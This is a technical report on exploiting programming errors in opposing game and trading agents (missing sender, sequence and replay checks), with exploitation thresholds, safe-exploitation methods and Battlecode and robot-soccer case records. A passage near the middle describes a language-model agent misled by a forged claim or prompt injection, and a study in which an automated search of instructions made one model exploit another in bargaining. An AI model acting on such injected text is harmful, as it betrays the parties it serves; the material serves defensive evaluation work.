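# Exploiting programming errors in opposing agents, and what it means for fair multi-agent evaluation

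## Programmed opponents, messages and the checks they omit

Programs play against other programs in university contests, in research on poker and bargaining, and in markets where trading software places orders without a person approving each one. Researchers also set language models against each other in games and rank them by the results. In all these settings, a player can win by choosing better moves, or because its opponent's code contains a mistake that makes it hand a good to the wrong buyer, for example, or crash on a message that is too short. A win of the second kind counts as much as any other, but it is weaker evidence of who plays the game well.

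In this report, an agent is a program that chooses one player's actions, or a language model that a program runs to choose them. The match server is the software that runs the game, passes messages between agents and enforces the rules. The protocol is the set of rules on who may send which message, in what form and in what order.

### How a match runs

Battlecode, a programming contest run by MIT students, is a typical example. Entrants write their code in advance and cannot change it during a match. Under the published rules (Battlecode, 2012), the match server runs the robots one at a time in each round, in the order they were created, and a robot's attack or message takes effect before the next robot runs. Each robot has its own copy of the team's code and a fixed budget of computation, and it can learn what its teammates know only through radio messages.

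Those messages need a protocol, which is easiest to read as a list of states and the messages allowed in each. *Internet Poker Protocol (IPP)* (Ferguson, 1999) defines a compact one for poker programs. The server sends a player a question, and the question determines which answers are permitted.

| Server's message | Permitted answers |
|---|---|
| ACTION? BLIND (a compulsory first bet) | BLIND, or TAPOUT if short of money |
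| ACTION? STRADDLE (a compulsory second bet) | STRADDLE, FOLD or TAPOUT |
| ACTION? OWING (an ordinary turn to bet) | CALL, RAISE or FOLD; OPEN or CHECK only before anyone has opened the betting; TAPOUT only if short of money |
| BEAT? (at the showdown) | NO, or YES with a better hand |
| DEAL, FLOP, WINNER and other announcements | None |

The server sends a reply beginning with ERROR if a program tries to check after the betting has opened or to bet more than it has. It copies each valid move to the other players in a message that begins with FROM and the player's name. The server writes that name, so no player can send a move under another's name. The Annual Computer Poker Competition's *acpc server* also prevents this, by opening a separate port for each seat and identifying the sender by the port at which a message arrives.

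Trading protocols have the same structure. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002) standardised one called Contract Net. An agent with a job to give out sends a call for proposals, and other agents propose or refuse. The first agent accepts some proposals and rejects the rest, and the chosen agents later report that they have done the work or failed.

An agent's own code must contain this list in some form, keep track of the state of the exchange, and reject any message that does not belong there. A protocol error is a fault in this code that makes the agent accept, send or act on a message the protocol does not allow. An agent is faulty if it has a protocol error that others can use, and sound otherwise. Even careless code is fairly safe behind a strict poker server, because the server stops most bad messages. The risk is much greater where agents write to each other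 directly or where the server passes on whatever it receives.

### A seller that accepts too much

Consider a market with three agents, in which B has a good to sell and the going price is 70. B offers it to A at 40, perhaps in return for something A did earlier. The exchange follows a simple pattern that FIPA also standardised, under the name Propose: one agent offers to do something, and does it once an agent that received the offer accepts. Add the rule that a new offer cancels the one before it. B's programmer writes this:

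```
count = 0
current = none
offers = {}

make_offer(buyer, price):
    count = count + 1
    current = count
    offers[count] = (buyer, price)
    send(buyer, OFFER, count, price)

on_message(sender, type, n):
    if type == ACCEPT:
        (buyer, price) = offers[n]
        sell(to = sender, at = price)
```

The code passes any test in which the other agents behave. But suppose C has seen the offer on a shared channel and sends ACCEPT with the number 1. B's program looks up offer 1, finds the price of 40 and sells to C. C resells at 70 and gains 30. B has given up 30 and has nothing left to deliver to A. One line, placed just before the sale, prevents this:

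```
        if sender != buyer: return
```

This is a sender check, a test that a message comes from the party entitled to send it.

Now change the story. B offers the good to C at 40, C does not answer, and B later raises the price to 70 in a second offer. C then accepts offer 1. The program finds C on record as the buyer for that offer, so the sender check lets the message through and B sells at 40 a good for which it now wants 70. The missing line is a different one:

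```
        if n != current: return
```

That is a sequence check, which tests whether a message is new and belongs to the current step of the exchange. Neither line can replace the other. In the first story, offer 1 was still current, so a sequence check alone would have let C buy.

In a replay, an agent resends an old message that was once valid so that the receiver acts on it a second time. C's late ACCEPT was not a replay, because C had not sent it before. But if B holds ten units and sells one to C under a current offer, C can send the same ACCEPT again. The second ACCEPT passes both lines, and B sells another unit at the same price. To prevent this, the program must also set `current` to `none` after each sale.

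C's message in the first story carried C's own name, so it was not forged either. B's code never compared that name with the buyer's. In a forged message, the sender poses as another party. If agents fill in the sender field themselves, C can write A's name there and pass the sender check, so the check is only as reliable as the source of the name. In this market C would gain little from the forgery, since the good would go to A, who would have to pay for it. Forgery is more useful where the receiver will act on information in the message.

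### The same omissions in real programs

Battlecode has given its entrants several chances to forge messages. Under the rules in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Battlecode 2013 Gameplay Specs* (2013), both teams wrote to a single board of 65,536 channels, each of which held one integer and no sender's name. The organisers told entrants that broadcasts might interfere with each other "either by accident or on purpose", so a team could overwrite its rival's messages or plant false ones within the rules.

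In Battlecode 2020, teams communicated by posting messages of seven integers to a ledger that both teams could read. *Battlecode 2020 Postmortem* (stonet2000, 2020) describes a finals match in which the team Prasici "was able to hack" the communication of the team Steam Locomotive. This gave Steam Locomotive's units false information, which stonet2000 says was probably about the location of their own headquarters, and the units did not defend the headquarters. stonet2000 reached the same finals but belonged to neither team, so the account is good evidence that the trick worked but weaker evidence of exactly how.

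A team could protect itself. Hahn (2020), in another *Battlecode 2020 Postmortem*, explains that the team "confused" filled six of the seven integers with information and used the last as a hash, a number that the program computes from other data and can recompute to verify a message. As long as opponents do not know the formula, a correct hash works as a signature. A hash of the content alone would do nothing against replay, though: an opponent could copy all seven integers from the public ledger, hash included. (In the current edition the server does part of this work, since Battlecode (2026) has it attach the sender's ID and the round number to each robot's call.)

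Even careful programmers sometimes verify who wrote a message without verifying that it is new. CPS-VO's *Replay Attack*, a lesson on securing robots, explains that strong secret keys do not stop a replay, because the attacker can copy a message without reading or altering it. The lesson's remedy is to number the commands and have the robot ignore any whose number is not higher than the last.

A weaker version of that remedy can fail. MITRE, an American research organisation, runs a security contest in which student teams attack one another's devices. In one team's account of its design (MITRE, 2022), the microcontroller had no clock, so the team could not timestamp its messages. The device instead stored the keyed hashes of the sixteen most recent genuine messages and discarded any new message whose hash matched one of them. An attacker with hours to spare can wait until sixteen newer messages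 have pushed an old one out of the store, then send the old one again. The messages did contain a counter, apparently just to make every hash different. The device would not have needed the store if it had refused any message whose count was not higher than the last.

A bot that does not check the length or format of a message usually crashes when either is unexpected. In 2020 the Battlecode documentation and the game specifications contradicted each other for a while, and before the first tournament Hahn's team sometimes sent two integers where other teams expected seven. Some of the other bots read past the end of the message, which raised an array error and crashed them. Hahn's team had not intended this and later padded its messages with zeros. Doing it deliberately would have cost very little, since most bots in that edition paid one unit of the game's currency per message. Even a permitted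 message can have a form that a careless receiver does not expect. In the 2012 game any field of a message could be empty, and the only limit on size was a cost that rose with each byte.

Checking whose turn it is, or more generally which step the exchange has reached, matters because a message that is harmless at one step can do damage at another. In a Contract Net exchange, a report of finished work is the last message. If the agent that gave out the job pays on any such report without checking whether it accepted that contractor's proposal, a contractor can skip the bidding, report the work as done and be paid. JADE, a Java toolkit for building agents, includes code that guards against this. Its *ContractNetInitiator* is a finite state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states. If a message belongs to the right conversation but breaks the protocol's order,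 the machine sends it to a separate method, `handleOutOfSequence`. A programmer who writes the exchange by hand has to remember to handle such messages.

The last omission is code to catch errors when something fails anyway. Under the 2012 Battlecode rules, a robot died and left the game if its code raised an error and did not catch it. The organisers gave an example that involves no hostile message. One line of code lists the nearby robots, and the next line inspects the first of them. If the round changes between the two lines, that robot may have moved out of range, and the inspection raises an error. Robots could not catch some errors, such as running out of memory.

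Waiting without a time limit is another form of the same fault. An agent that calls for proposals and waits for every answer will wait forever if one recipient never responds. FIPA therefore put a deadline into the call, after which the caller automatically rejects late proposals. Servers also set limits. The poker server has a default limit for each response and for each hand, and under the 2026 Battlecode rules a team that exceeds its total running time loses the whole set of games. An opponent may therefore benefit from staying silent, or from giving a slow program more to read. Crashes and overruns are protocol errors only in a loose sense, because the agent sends nothing where the protocol requires an answer, but the opponent still wins.

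### Weak play, broken servers and misleading text

Suppose the seller, B, had offered A a price of 40 only because it valued the good badly. A accepts, resells at 70 and gains 30, exactly what C gained by accepting an offer that was not addressed to it. B's code has followed the protocol here, and its price was a legal but weak strategy, like that of a poker program that folds to every raise. Weak play and faulty code can therefore produce the same profit, but an evaluator can tell them apart from the message log. Someone who knows only the protocol, and nothing about good play, could see that B should have refused C's ACCEPT and could find nothing wrong with A's.

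Unlike an error in an opponent's code, a flaw in the match server can be exploited even against opponents whose code is sound. Battlecode's 2012 rules threatened immediate disqualification for such exploits, which included communicating without messages, getting round the limit on computation and shutting down the game engine. A robot with unlimited computation has an advantage over every opponent. One way to tell the two kinds of exploit apart is to rerun the match against a sound agent of similar playing strength. If the gain disappears, it came from the opponent's code. If it remains, the server flaw is the more likely cause, though the winner may simply be the better player. In 2013, by contrast, the organisers had announced that teams could interfere with each other through the message board, so a team that lost to a false message was at fault for not checking it.

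Language models make protocol errors harder to distinguish from errors of judgement. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, points out that modern agents often communicate through free-form text rather than rigidly defined interfaces. Few messages can break a protocol that allows any sentence. Suppose B is now a language model, and C tells it that A has withdrawn and wants C to have the good at 40. The message carries C's true name, arrives in turn and is well formed, so if B believes it, B has made an error of judgement. B makes the same kind of error if it obeys a prompt injection, which is text written so that a model takes it as an instruction from someone entitled to give one. But the program around the model can still contain an ordinary protocol error. If it pastes C's sentence into the model's input without C's name, the model cannot check who sent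 it, and the fault lies in the code.

Some cases are hard to classify. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes one from a 1997 graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin. The students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry used a neural network developed through simulated evolution, which came to open with a move extremely far from the rest of the play. Opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

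The move was valid under the protocol, and the losing programs failed to answer it. This points to a fault in their code, because a program that stored only the occupied squares would have survived and then faced a rival that had wasted its first move. The losses were not evidence of weak play, since the programs never got to play. An organiser could reply that the real mistake was in the rules, which let players name any coordinate even though every entry ran on a machine with finite memory. Intention doesn't settle where the fault lies, because nobody designed the move as an attack. The evolutionary process kept the networks that made it because they won.

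## When it pays to exploit a faulty opponent

In the three-agent market, C made 30 because B's program sold to whoever sent ACCEPT. C could not count on this, since many sellers check the sender, and C would gain nothing by sending ACCEPT to one of them. Whether C should try depends on how common the fault is and how much C loses if the attempt fails. If C and B will meet again, it also depends on what B does next.

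### What an error adds to the game

A best response to an opponent is the strategy that earns the most, on average, against what that opponent actually does. In an equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average payoff against any opponent, and that payoff is the value of the game. The exploitability of a strategy is how far below this value its payoff falls against the worst-case opponent. If u(x, y) is the average payoff of strategy x against strategy y, then:

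```
value:           v     = max over x of ( min over y of u(x, y) )
exploitability:  ex(x) = v - min over y of u(x, y)
```

An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, but it can win far less from a weak opponent than a strategy designed to exploit that opponent. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) matched programs against each other at two-player Texas hold'em. Their near-equilibrium program beat a weak program called A60 by 93 millibets a hand (a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller fixed bet). A counter-strategy computed specifically for A60 beat it by 2,170, nearly three times the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand.

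A60 played badly within the rules, whereas a protocol error gives an effect to moves that the official game does not list. In the market, C can legally only buy at 70 and resell at 70, so it earns nothing from equilibrium play or from the best legal response to B's program. If C can also send an ACCEPT for A's offer, its best response earns 30. Solving the official game perfectly would not reveal this gain.

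### The break-even share

Suppose a share q of possible opponents has the fault. A successful attempt gains g compared with ordinary play, and a failed one costs c. The average result of an attempt is q × g − (1 − q) × c, which is positive when

```
q > c / (c + g)
```

With g = 30 and c = 2, the threshold is 2/32, or 1/16. If one opponent in ten is faulty, the agent gains 1.2 points per attempt on average, even though nine attempts in ten fail.

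Adding a 10% chance of a 20-point penalty to every attempt, successful or not, lowers the expected score by 2 points. The attempt is then worthwhile only when 30q − 2(1 − q) − 2 is positive, so the threshold doubles to 1/8. If one opponent in ten is faulty, the agent now loses 0.8 points per attempt on average. In general, an expected penalty of f moves the threshold to (c + f)/(c + g). To make the attempt unprofitable even against an opponent that is certainly faulty, an organiser needs f to be at least g. At a 10% detection rate, that requires a penalty of at least 300 points.

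The formula treats every point as equally valuable, which is not always right. An agent that needs 25 points in the last round to win a match should accept worse odds than the formula requires, and one that is comfortably ahead should insist on better odds.

### Finding out whether an opponent is faulty

An agent rarely knows q, but it can often test an opponent at little loss. C could first send an ACCEPT for a nearly worthless good that B has offered to someone else. Suppose this probe lowers C's payoff by 0.5 and always reveals the fault. If C then attacks only the opponents that fail the test, it gains 30q − 0.5 on average, which is positive whenever q exceeds 1/60. This is better than attacking every opponent without testing, unless more than three quarters of opponents are faulty.

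One message is often enough to confirm that a program lacks a sender check, because the check is missing every time. Weak play takes far longer to confirm. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) considers an opponent that takes some action 28% of the time where equilibrium play would take it 10% of the time. Establishing that difference takes on the order of a thousand observations, but the paper's 800-hand matches supplied only tens for each type of situation. One of the agents tested kept probing suspected weaknesses until its winnings confirmed them. Against three of 24 opponents, they never did, and the probing left the agent with an overall loss. A crash that depends on timing is similarly hard to confirm, so an agent that probes for one should decide in advance when to give up.

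An agent gives up nothing by reading logs of past matches, but they may not contain the event that would reveal a fault. If nobody has ever sent B an improper ACCEPT, the logs can't show how B handles one. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, proves that poker logs can also mislead, because a player who folds keeps its cards hidden. Suppose an opponent facing a bet can only fold or call, and an analyst estimates how often it folds a given hand using only the hands it revealed. The estimate will be zero whatever the true rate, and more data will only make the analyst more confident in it.

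Guo's remedy is a probe that carries the hand to a showdown while keeping the agent's worst-case average loss within a set limit. Against an opponent that folded too often in the last betting round, a million hands with such probes raised the gain the agent could certify by about 43% over collecting public actions alone. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) presents a method for modeling a fixed opponent consistently, but Guo points out that such guarantees assume play reaches the relevant situations.

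An agent that recognises its opponent can replace the general share q with that program's own record, but the record may be out of date. Johanson and colleagues had two poker programs, S1239 and S1399, that differed only in how long the same solver had run. Against S1239, the counter-strategy built for it won 106 millibets a hand, while the one built for S1399 won only 75. By contrast, the gain from exploiting a missing check stays the same until someone edits that line of code, and then disappears.

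Reading the opponent's code can settle the question before the first move, and some experiments with programs written by language models allow it.

### Bait

An opponent can also plant a fault deliberately. Game theorists call this the get-taught-and-exploited problem, where a player loses small amounts on purpose to teach its rival a pattern, then profits from the rival's response. For example, B might honour C's improper ACCEPT on two cheap goods. C then promises a customer a large order, expecting to buy the goods from B at 40 a unit. This time B rejects the improper ACCEPT, and C has to buy them elsewhere at whatever price it can get.

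Suppose C faces a hundred opponents, of which ten are faulty, two are laying bait and the rest are sound, and its probe picks out the first twelve. Attacking the ten faulty opponents earns C 300 in total, but if it loses 200 in each trap, it ends up 100 behind. A more careful probe of the same kind would not help much, because whoever lays the bait will make sure it passes. Capping the stake helps if C can still earn 30 from each faulty opponent. With at most 50 at risk per attack, C loses 100 to the traps and ends up 200 ahead.

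Li and Huang tested a cap of this kind in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker. Their bait opponent played badly until the agent adapted, then switched to the best response to the agent's new strategy. With a limit on its worst-case loss, the agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, while the same system without the limit lost 1.25. This is strong evidence for a cap, but the researchers programmed the bait themselves, and the result doesn't show how often real opponents use it. Bait also costs B money, because B sells its cheap goods below their price, so it makes sense only where enough agents are looking for faults.

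### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues worked out how to gain the most from an opponent model for a given amount of risk. The agent solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and otherwise plays as it likes. The agent's equilibrium strategy in that game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1. The researchers had in mind a program whose designer has probably improved it since the last match, so that it follows the old pattern in perhaps 75% of hands.

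In the market, this gives the same threshold formula, with the worst-case loss in place of the average one. With probability p, B has the fault and C gains 30. Otherwise C loses L, the most B can make it lose. The attack is worthwhile if p is above L/(L + 30). If the worst B can do is ignore the message, C loses 2 and the threshold is still 1/16. If B can spring a 200-point trap, C needs to be about 87% sure that B has the fault.

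The proven guarantee is that each restricted Nash response, whatever its exploitability, earns as much against the model as any strategy that is no more exploitable. In the poker experiments, a modest sacrifice of profit bought a large reduction in risk. The researchers chose p so that the response's exploitability in their simplified version of the game was about 100 millibets a hand, then played the full game:

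| Strategy | Result against A60 | Result against the near-equilibrium program | Average over eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 0 | 56 |
| Best response to a model of A60 | 2,170 | −620 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to that model | 582 | −45 | 78 |

The best response beat A60 and lost to all seven other programs. The restricted response gave up most of the profit from A60 but had a better average than the near-equilibrium program. Each model typically required five million hands of training data.

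### Safe exploitation

A restricted Nash response can still earn less than the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, found a way to exploit opponents without that risk. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, report that Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible.

The method depends on "gifts". An opponent gives a gift when it plays a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent's, so it loses something even to an agent that is not trying to exploit it. The agent keeps a running total, k, starting at zero. After each round it adds the amount by which its expected payoff exceeded the value of the game, cautiously assuming that the opponent would have played perfectly in every situation that did not arise. In one version, the agent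 plays an equilibrium strategy until k is at least as large as the exploitability of its best response to the opponent, then switches to that best response. If the opponent made its earlier mistakes on purpose to draw the agent into exploitable play, the agent loses in expectation no more than the opponent had already given away. Its expected total over the match is therefore at least what equilibrium play guarantees.

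Some mistakes are not gifts, meaning that an equilibrium strategy gains nothing from them. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy of choosing at random breaks even on average against every opponent, including one that always plays rock. A strictly safe agent risks only what it has gained from gifts, so it can never switch to paper against this opponent.

Many protocol errors are like this. A program that crashes during ordinary play and forfeits has given a gift. B's missing sender check, by contrast, yields nothing until someone sends an improper ACCEPT, and whoever sends one to a sound seller loses 2 points. A strictly safe C would have to wait until B had given away 2 points in some other way, or 200 if C had to allow for a trap. It would therefore pass up many attempts that the threshold formula recommends, because it needs a guarantee against every possible opponent, while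 the formula averages over the likely ones.

Li and Huang's method, published in July 2026, is a compromise that sets a fixed loss budget for every hand. The agent counts how often the opponent takes each action and treats a difference from equilibrium as real only when the confidence interval excludes the equilibrium frequency by a margin. It then computes a restricted response to the confirmed differences. Before playing the complete strategy, it calculates exactly how much a perfect adversary could win against it, and discards the strategy if that amount exceeds the budget. A bad opponent model can therefore reduce the agent's gain but cannot push its expected loss over the budget.

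With a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, the agent gained 0.209 on average late in its matches against 24 opponents. A player with perfect knowledge of those opponents would have gained 1.169. The agent did worse in a larger version of the game against three opponents that each made an isolated blunder. It won nothing in 800 hands because the situation came up too rarely to confirm the blunder, while a best response would have won at least 1.30 chips a hand. An agent that waits for ordinary play to expose a protocol error may also see the error too rarely to confirm it.

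An agent can also learn to exploit opponents through training, without explicitly calculating the risk. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a varied pool of weak opponents. It learned to exploit weak opponents, including kinds it had not faced in training, and performed no worse against equilibrium players. Because this finding is experimental, it is less reassuring about an opponent that sets out to deceive the agent.

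### Errors outside the modelled game

All the proofs above concern strategies within a specified game. Guo's limit on losses, for instance, holds against every opponent strategy in that game, however wrong the agent's beliefs about the opponent are. Whether the limit still holds after a protocol error depends on which player acted outside the game's rules.

If the agent sends only legal moves, and the match server turns everything the opponent does into a legal move or a forfeit, the guarantee still holds, because a faulty opponent is then just another strategy, probably a poor one. But the agent also misses the extra profit from triggering the fault, because it never considers the message that would do so. A method that examines too little of the game can miss even mistakes made with legal moves. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) points out that earlier methods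 for large games assumed rational play beyond the depth they searched, so they could adapt to only a small part of what the opponent did.

Once the agent sends an improper message, the guarantee no longer holds, because the model doesn't include that message or any penalty, disqualification or trap that might follow. The agent can add the message and its possible consequences to the model and solve the game again. In the market, these might be a gain of 30, a loss of 2 and a loss of 200. The proofs then apply to the enlarged game, but the bound is reliable only if the agent has guessed correctly that it can't lose more than 200. If a server passes on anything it receives, even an agent that follows the rules has no guarantee, because its opponent may send a message that the agent's code mishandles.

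Poker programs show how much a model can differ from the real game. Full no-limit hold'em was too big to solve, so designers treated similar hands as identical or allowed only a few bet sizes. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) reports that existing bots, including the second and third best in that year's Annual Computer Poker Competition, could lose substantially more to a well-chosen opponent making only legal bets than by folding every hand. Jeary and Turrini respond with a weaker guarantee. Their agent starts from an imperfect strategy and does no worse, in expectation, than that strategy's worst case.

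In the market, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees much less than in a two-player zero-sum game, because there are three agents and trade can benefit both sides. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea behind restricted Nash responses to games with more players and shared interests. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, by Damer and Gini, balances a prediction about an opponent against a guaranteed worst case in two-player games that are not zero-sum. The threshold formula applies unchanged because it is only an average, but it has to include every later loss the attempt will cause.

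### When the two agents meet again

Those later losses are the main argument against exploiting a fault. Suppose C and B meet ten times, and at each meeting they also do honest business worth 2 to C. C starts trying the exploit at the first meeting and stops if that attempt fails. As before, C gains 30 if an attempt succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, and the organiser imposes no penalty.

| What happens after the first attempt | Share of faulty opponents needed |
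|---|---|
| The fault remains and C uses it at all ten meetings | 1/151 |
| The opponent repairs the fault after one loss | 1/16 |
| Sound opponents refuse all further business; faulty ones never notice, and C uses the fault ten times | 1/16 |
| Every opponent refuses further business, even if the attempt succeeded | 5/8 |
| As in the previous row, but honest business is worth 5 a meeting | The attempt never pays |

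In the fourth row, C gives up nine later deals worth 18 in total, so the exploit is worth trying only if 30q − 2(1 − q) − 18 is positive. In the last row, C gives up 45 to gain at most 30. Repetition can therefore make an exploit worth trying even when it is very unlikely to work, or not worth trying even when it is certain to work.

A faulty agent can be repaired quickly. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had one language model, the attacker, bargain with others over 100 points. Each side had costs of 30, so a deal left 40 points of profit to share. An automated search kept whichever instructions earned the attacker the most. Against the model GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker's average profit rose from 20.5 to 65, so its victim was accepting deals at an average loss of 25. The researchers then had the victim condense its worst defeats into a few rules, which they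 added to its prompt. The victim then averaged a profit of 7 against the same attacker, which could therefore have averaged no more than 33.

They left out episodes with invalid actions, so these were errors of judgement rather than protocol errors. A protocol error such as a missing sender check should be even easier to repair, since the fix takes one line. Whether a fault is worth exploiting depends largely on when the opponent's programmer can repair it. In Battlecode, the code can't be changed during a match, so a fault that appears in the first round will still be there in the last.

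An exploited opponent can do more harm by retaliating than by refusing to deal. If a seller starts to overcharge C, C can walk away and lose only the honest business. But an agent in a poker match or a robot contest has to keep playing against an opponent that may now be looking for faults in the agent's own code.

C can avoid most of these losses by waiting until the tenth and last meeting. It then has no later business to lose, so the threshold falls back to 1/16 however B would have reacted. B's programmer can foresee this and have B refuse to trade at that meeting. If nobody knows which meeting is the last, C can't wait for it. When each meeting has a 90% chance of leading to another, C always expects nine more on average, so the threshold in the fourth row stays at 5/8 at every meeting.

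If B will repair the fault after one loss, C should save the exploit for a valuable occasion, but not indefinitely, because another agent may use the fault first or the programmer may find it. If the fault has a 10% chance of disappearing at each meeting, an exploit worth 30 today would have to be worth about 51 five meetings from now to justify waiting.

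## Hand-written agents: a robot soccer test and tournament records

The market example assumed that a certain share of sellers had a fault and that C knew what an exploit would earn. For real agents, somebody has to measure both, and hardly anyone has done this for hand-written programs. In the late 1990s, Peter Stone and Manuela Veloso ran one small controlled test of a defence against replay in simulated robot soccer. Most of the other evidence comes from contestants who wrote about their own tournaments.

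### Replayed messages in robot soccer

Stone and Veloso built CMUnited, a team of eleven separate programs for the simulation league of RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition. The players could talk to each other only on a single channel shared with their opponents, so an opponent could replay any message it heard.

Each message was a line of readable text. It gave the sender's number, a time stamp, the team's formation and the time the team had adopted it, the sender's position, the addressee and the content, such as "Where are you?" Stone (1998), in *Robustness to Active Interference*, explains that an opponent might get around a plain time stamp by noticing that one field always matched the clock and writing in the current time before repeating an old message. The teammates therefore disguised the time with a reversible function they had agreed on before the match, and ignored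 any message whose send time was too far from the present.

In the test, players computed the stamp by adding 37 to the send time and multiplying the result by the sender's number. They ignored any message more than one second old. If player 8 spoke when the clock read 300, the stamp was 8 × 337, or 2,696. A teammate divided by 8 and subtracted 37 to recover the send time of 300. If an opponent repeated the message more than a second later, the teammate would still get 300 and would ignore the message as old.

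The opposing team periodically repeated messages it had heard, 73 of them in a five-minute game. Each repeated message reached between 0 and 11 players, 3.6 on average. In total, players heard false messages about 260 times and ignored them every time. They also ignored one genuine message, because the sender's internal clock had drifted by more than a second. A wider time window would have let that message through but would also have given the opponents longer to repeat each message successfully.

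The opponents in this test did not know the formula and made no attempt to work it out. It would not have been difficult, because every message showed the sender's number and the opponents had a clock of their own. Suppose they had heard these three messages:

| Sender | Clock | Stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Player 8 | 300 | 2,696 |
| Player 8 | 310 | 2,776 |
| Player 5 | 300 | 1,685 |

Player 8's stamp rises by 80 while the clock rises by 10, so each unit of time adds 8, which is the sender's number. Subtracting 8 × 300 from the first stamp leaves 296, which is 8 × 37. Subtracting 5 × 300 from player 5's stamp leaves 185, which is 5 × 37. The opponents now have the constant and can forge a message from any player at any time. Stone acknowledges that opponents could crack a simple code by comparing messages with the clock. The remedy is a more complicated function or, if secrecy is critical, real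 encryption. The more messages the team will send, the more complicated the function needs to be, since each message gives the opponents another clue.

The opponents could even have forged messages without calculating a stamp, because the stamp in the test depended on the sender and the time but not on the content. An opponent that had just heard a player report its location could have kept the stamp, changed the coordinates and sent the altered message within the same second. Stone and Veloso considered exact copies sent that quickly and thought them unlikely to confuse anyone, because the content would presumably still be appropriate. That reasoning does not cover altered copies. The general design allows the function to use any field of the message, and a function that included the content would usually have exposed the change.

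The biggest gap in the test is that Stone and Veloso describe no game played without the stamp. The result is good evidence that the players rejected replayed messages, but not of how much harm those messages would otherwise have done. The harm would probably have depended on the message field. A player adopted a teammate's formation only if the team had set it later than the player's own, so an old message could not have undone a newer formation even without the stamp. But players recorded the sender's position without a similar check, so a replay could have convinced them that a teammate was back in a place it had left. However, the team could manage without most of its messages. A player that asked a teammate for its location and got no answer would pass to where it guessed the teammate was.

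One five-minute game would not have been enough to measure the harm. When Stone and Veloso compared two ways of positioning players, they had the teams play 38 ten-minute games because individual results varied so much. A fair test of the stamp would need a similar number of games with the check on and off.

A time stamp also doesn't keep other messages from drowning out a genuine one. In another of their experiments, a player asked all ten teammates where they were. One answer got through when everyone replied at once, but an average of eight did when the players spread their replies over about two and a half seconds. An opponent that shouted at the right moments could probably have blocked many genuine messages without forging any.

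### False and malformed messages in Battlecode

In Battlecode 2020, tricking an opponent was much cheaper than blocking its messages. A team could send a false message for 1 unit of soup, the game's currency. Blocking cost more because the public ledger accepted only the seven highest-paying messages each round. To keep out a message that paid 10 soup, a team had to post seven messages at 11 each. Hahn gives the total of 77 and explains that most teams preferred to spend their soup on robots. Most messages paid only 1 soup, so blocking one took 14, but the blocked message stayed in the queue and the team had to keep paying in later rounds to hold it back.

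Prasici's trick in the finals, which misled Steam Locomotive's robots about their own headquarters, therefore probably took very few resources. It could work because each robot saw only a small area and relied on the ledger for everything beyond it. The units that stayed away were landscapers, which teams used to move earth and build walls around their headquarters. A team lost the game if its headquarters flooded or was buried under 50 units of dirt.

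It is harder to judge how much the trick helped, because stonet2000 mentions it in a single sentence, without the score or the number of false messages. Prasici finished between ninth and twelfth of the sixteen finalists, and Steam Locomotive between thirteenth and sixteenth, so Prasici may have been the better team and might have won that match anyway.

Hahn's team, by comparison, accidentally crashed rival robots and still lost. Its two-integer messages could crash robots anywhere on the map, and a crashed robot was out of the game. This should have been a large advantage, because the 2020 game had no direct combat and very few ways to kill a unit. But the team went out of the first tournament early because its final submission had a bug that left holes in the base and let the water in. Hahn calls the crashes a "funny note" and does not record how many robots crashed or whether this affected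 any result.

Both writers say much more about bugs that no opponent triggered. Hahn blames nearly all of the team's losses on pathfinding, the code that steers robots around obstacles. stonet2000 lost a qualifying match when its own landscapers dug a hole next to the water and flooded their headquarters. The team Java Best Waifu lost the final of the seeding tournament to the team smite because its robots broke their own wall on some unusual maps. Going by these two accounts, a team would have gained more from fixing its own code than from exploiting bugs in its opponents' code.

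Team 047, which entered Battlecode in 2012, made a more systematic attempt to use its opponents' messages. Its scout robots recorded the messages they heard in practice matches and in the seeding tournament, and the team later tried to decode the logs. This was much harder than the team had expected, partly because almost every rival packed its data into strings of unprintable characters. The team mentions "some forays into various message attacks" but reports no success.

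It could still tell who had sent a message, because each rival's messages had a recognisable form:

| Rival | Form of its messages |
|---|---|
| Team 16 | Three integers and a map location; the third integer was the round number |
| Boxdrop and Yippee | An integer and a string |
| Apathy | A string, plus a hash and the round number disguised as a map location |

Two of these formats included the round number. If the robots compared it with the current round, they could have detected old messages. Apathy's hash could also have exposed a forged message. So at least some rivals seem to have expected interference, which may be another reason Team 047's attacks failed.

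The team used the recognition against only Team 16, the one opponent that dealt well with the team's usual plan of rushing the enemy's base from the start. When a scout recognised Team 16's messages, the robots switched to a waiting strategy that suited them better. They also saved the rival's identity in memory that lasted between games, so they knew it from the start of the second game in a match.

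Team 16's messages revealed who had sent them, so Team 047 could use specific knowledge of its opponent instead of a general guess. This was not a protocol error by Team 16, because its robots accepted nothing they should have refused. It is unknown whether the new strategy won any games, because Team 047 wrote its report before seeing it tested. The method had two weaknesses. The 2012 game penalized robots for computation, and Team 047 says the penalty was high for its busy scouts. A rival could also have triggered the waiting strategy on purpose by copying Team 16's message format.

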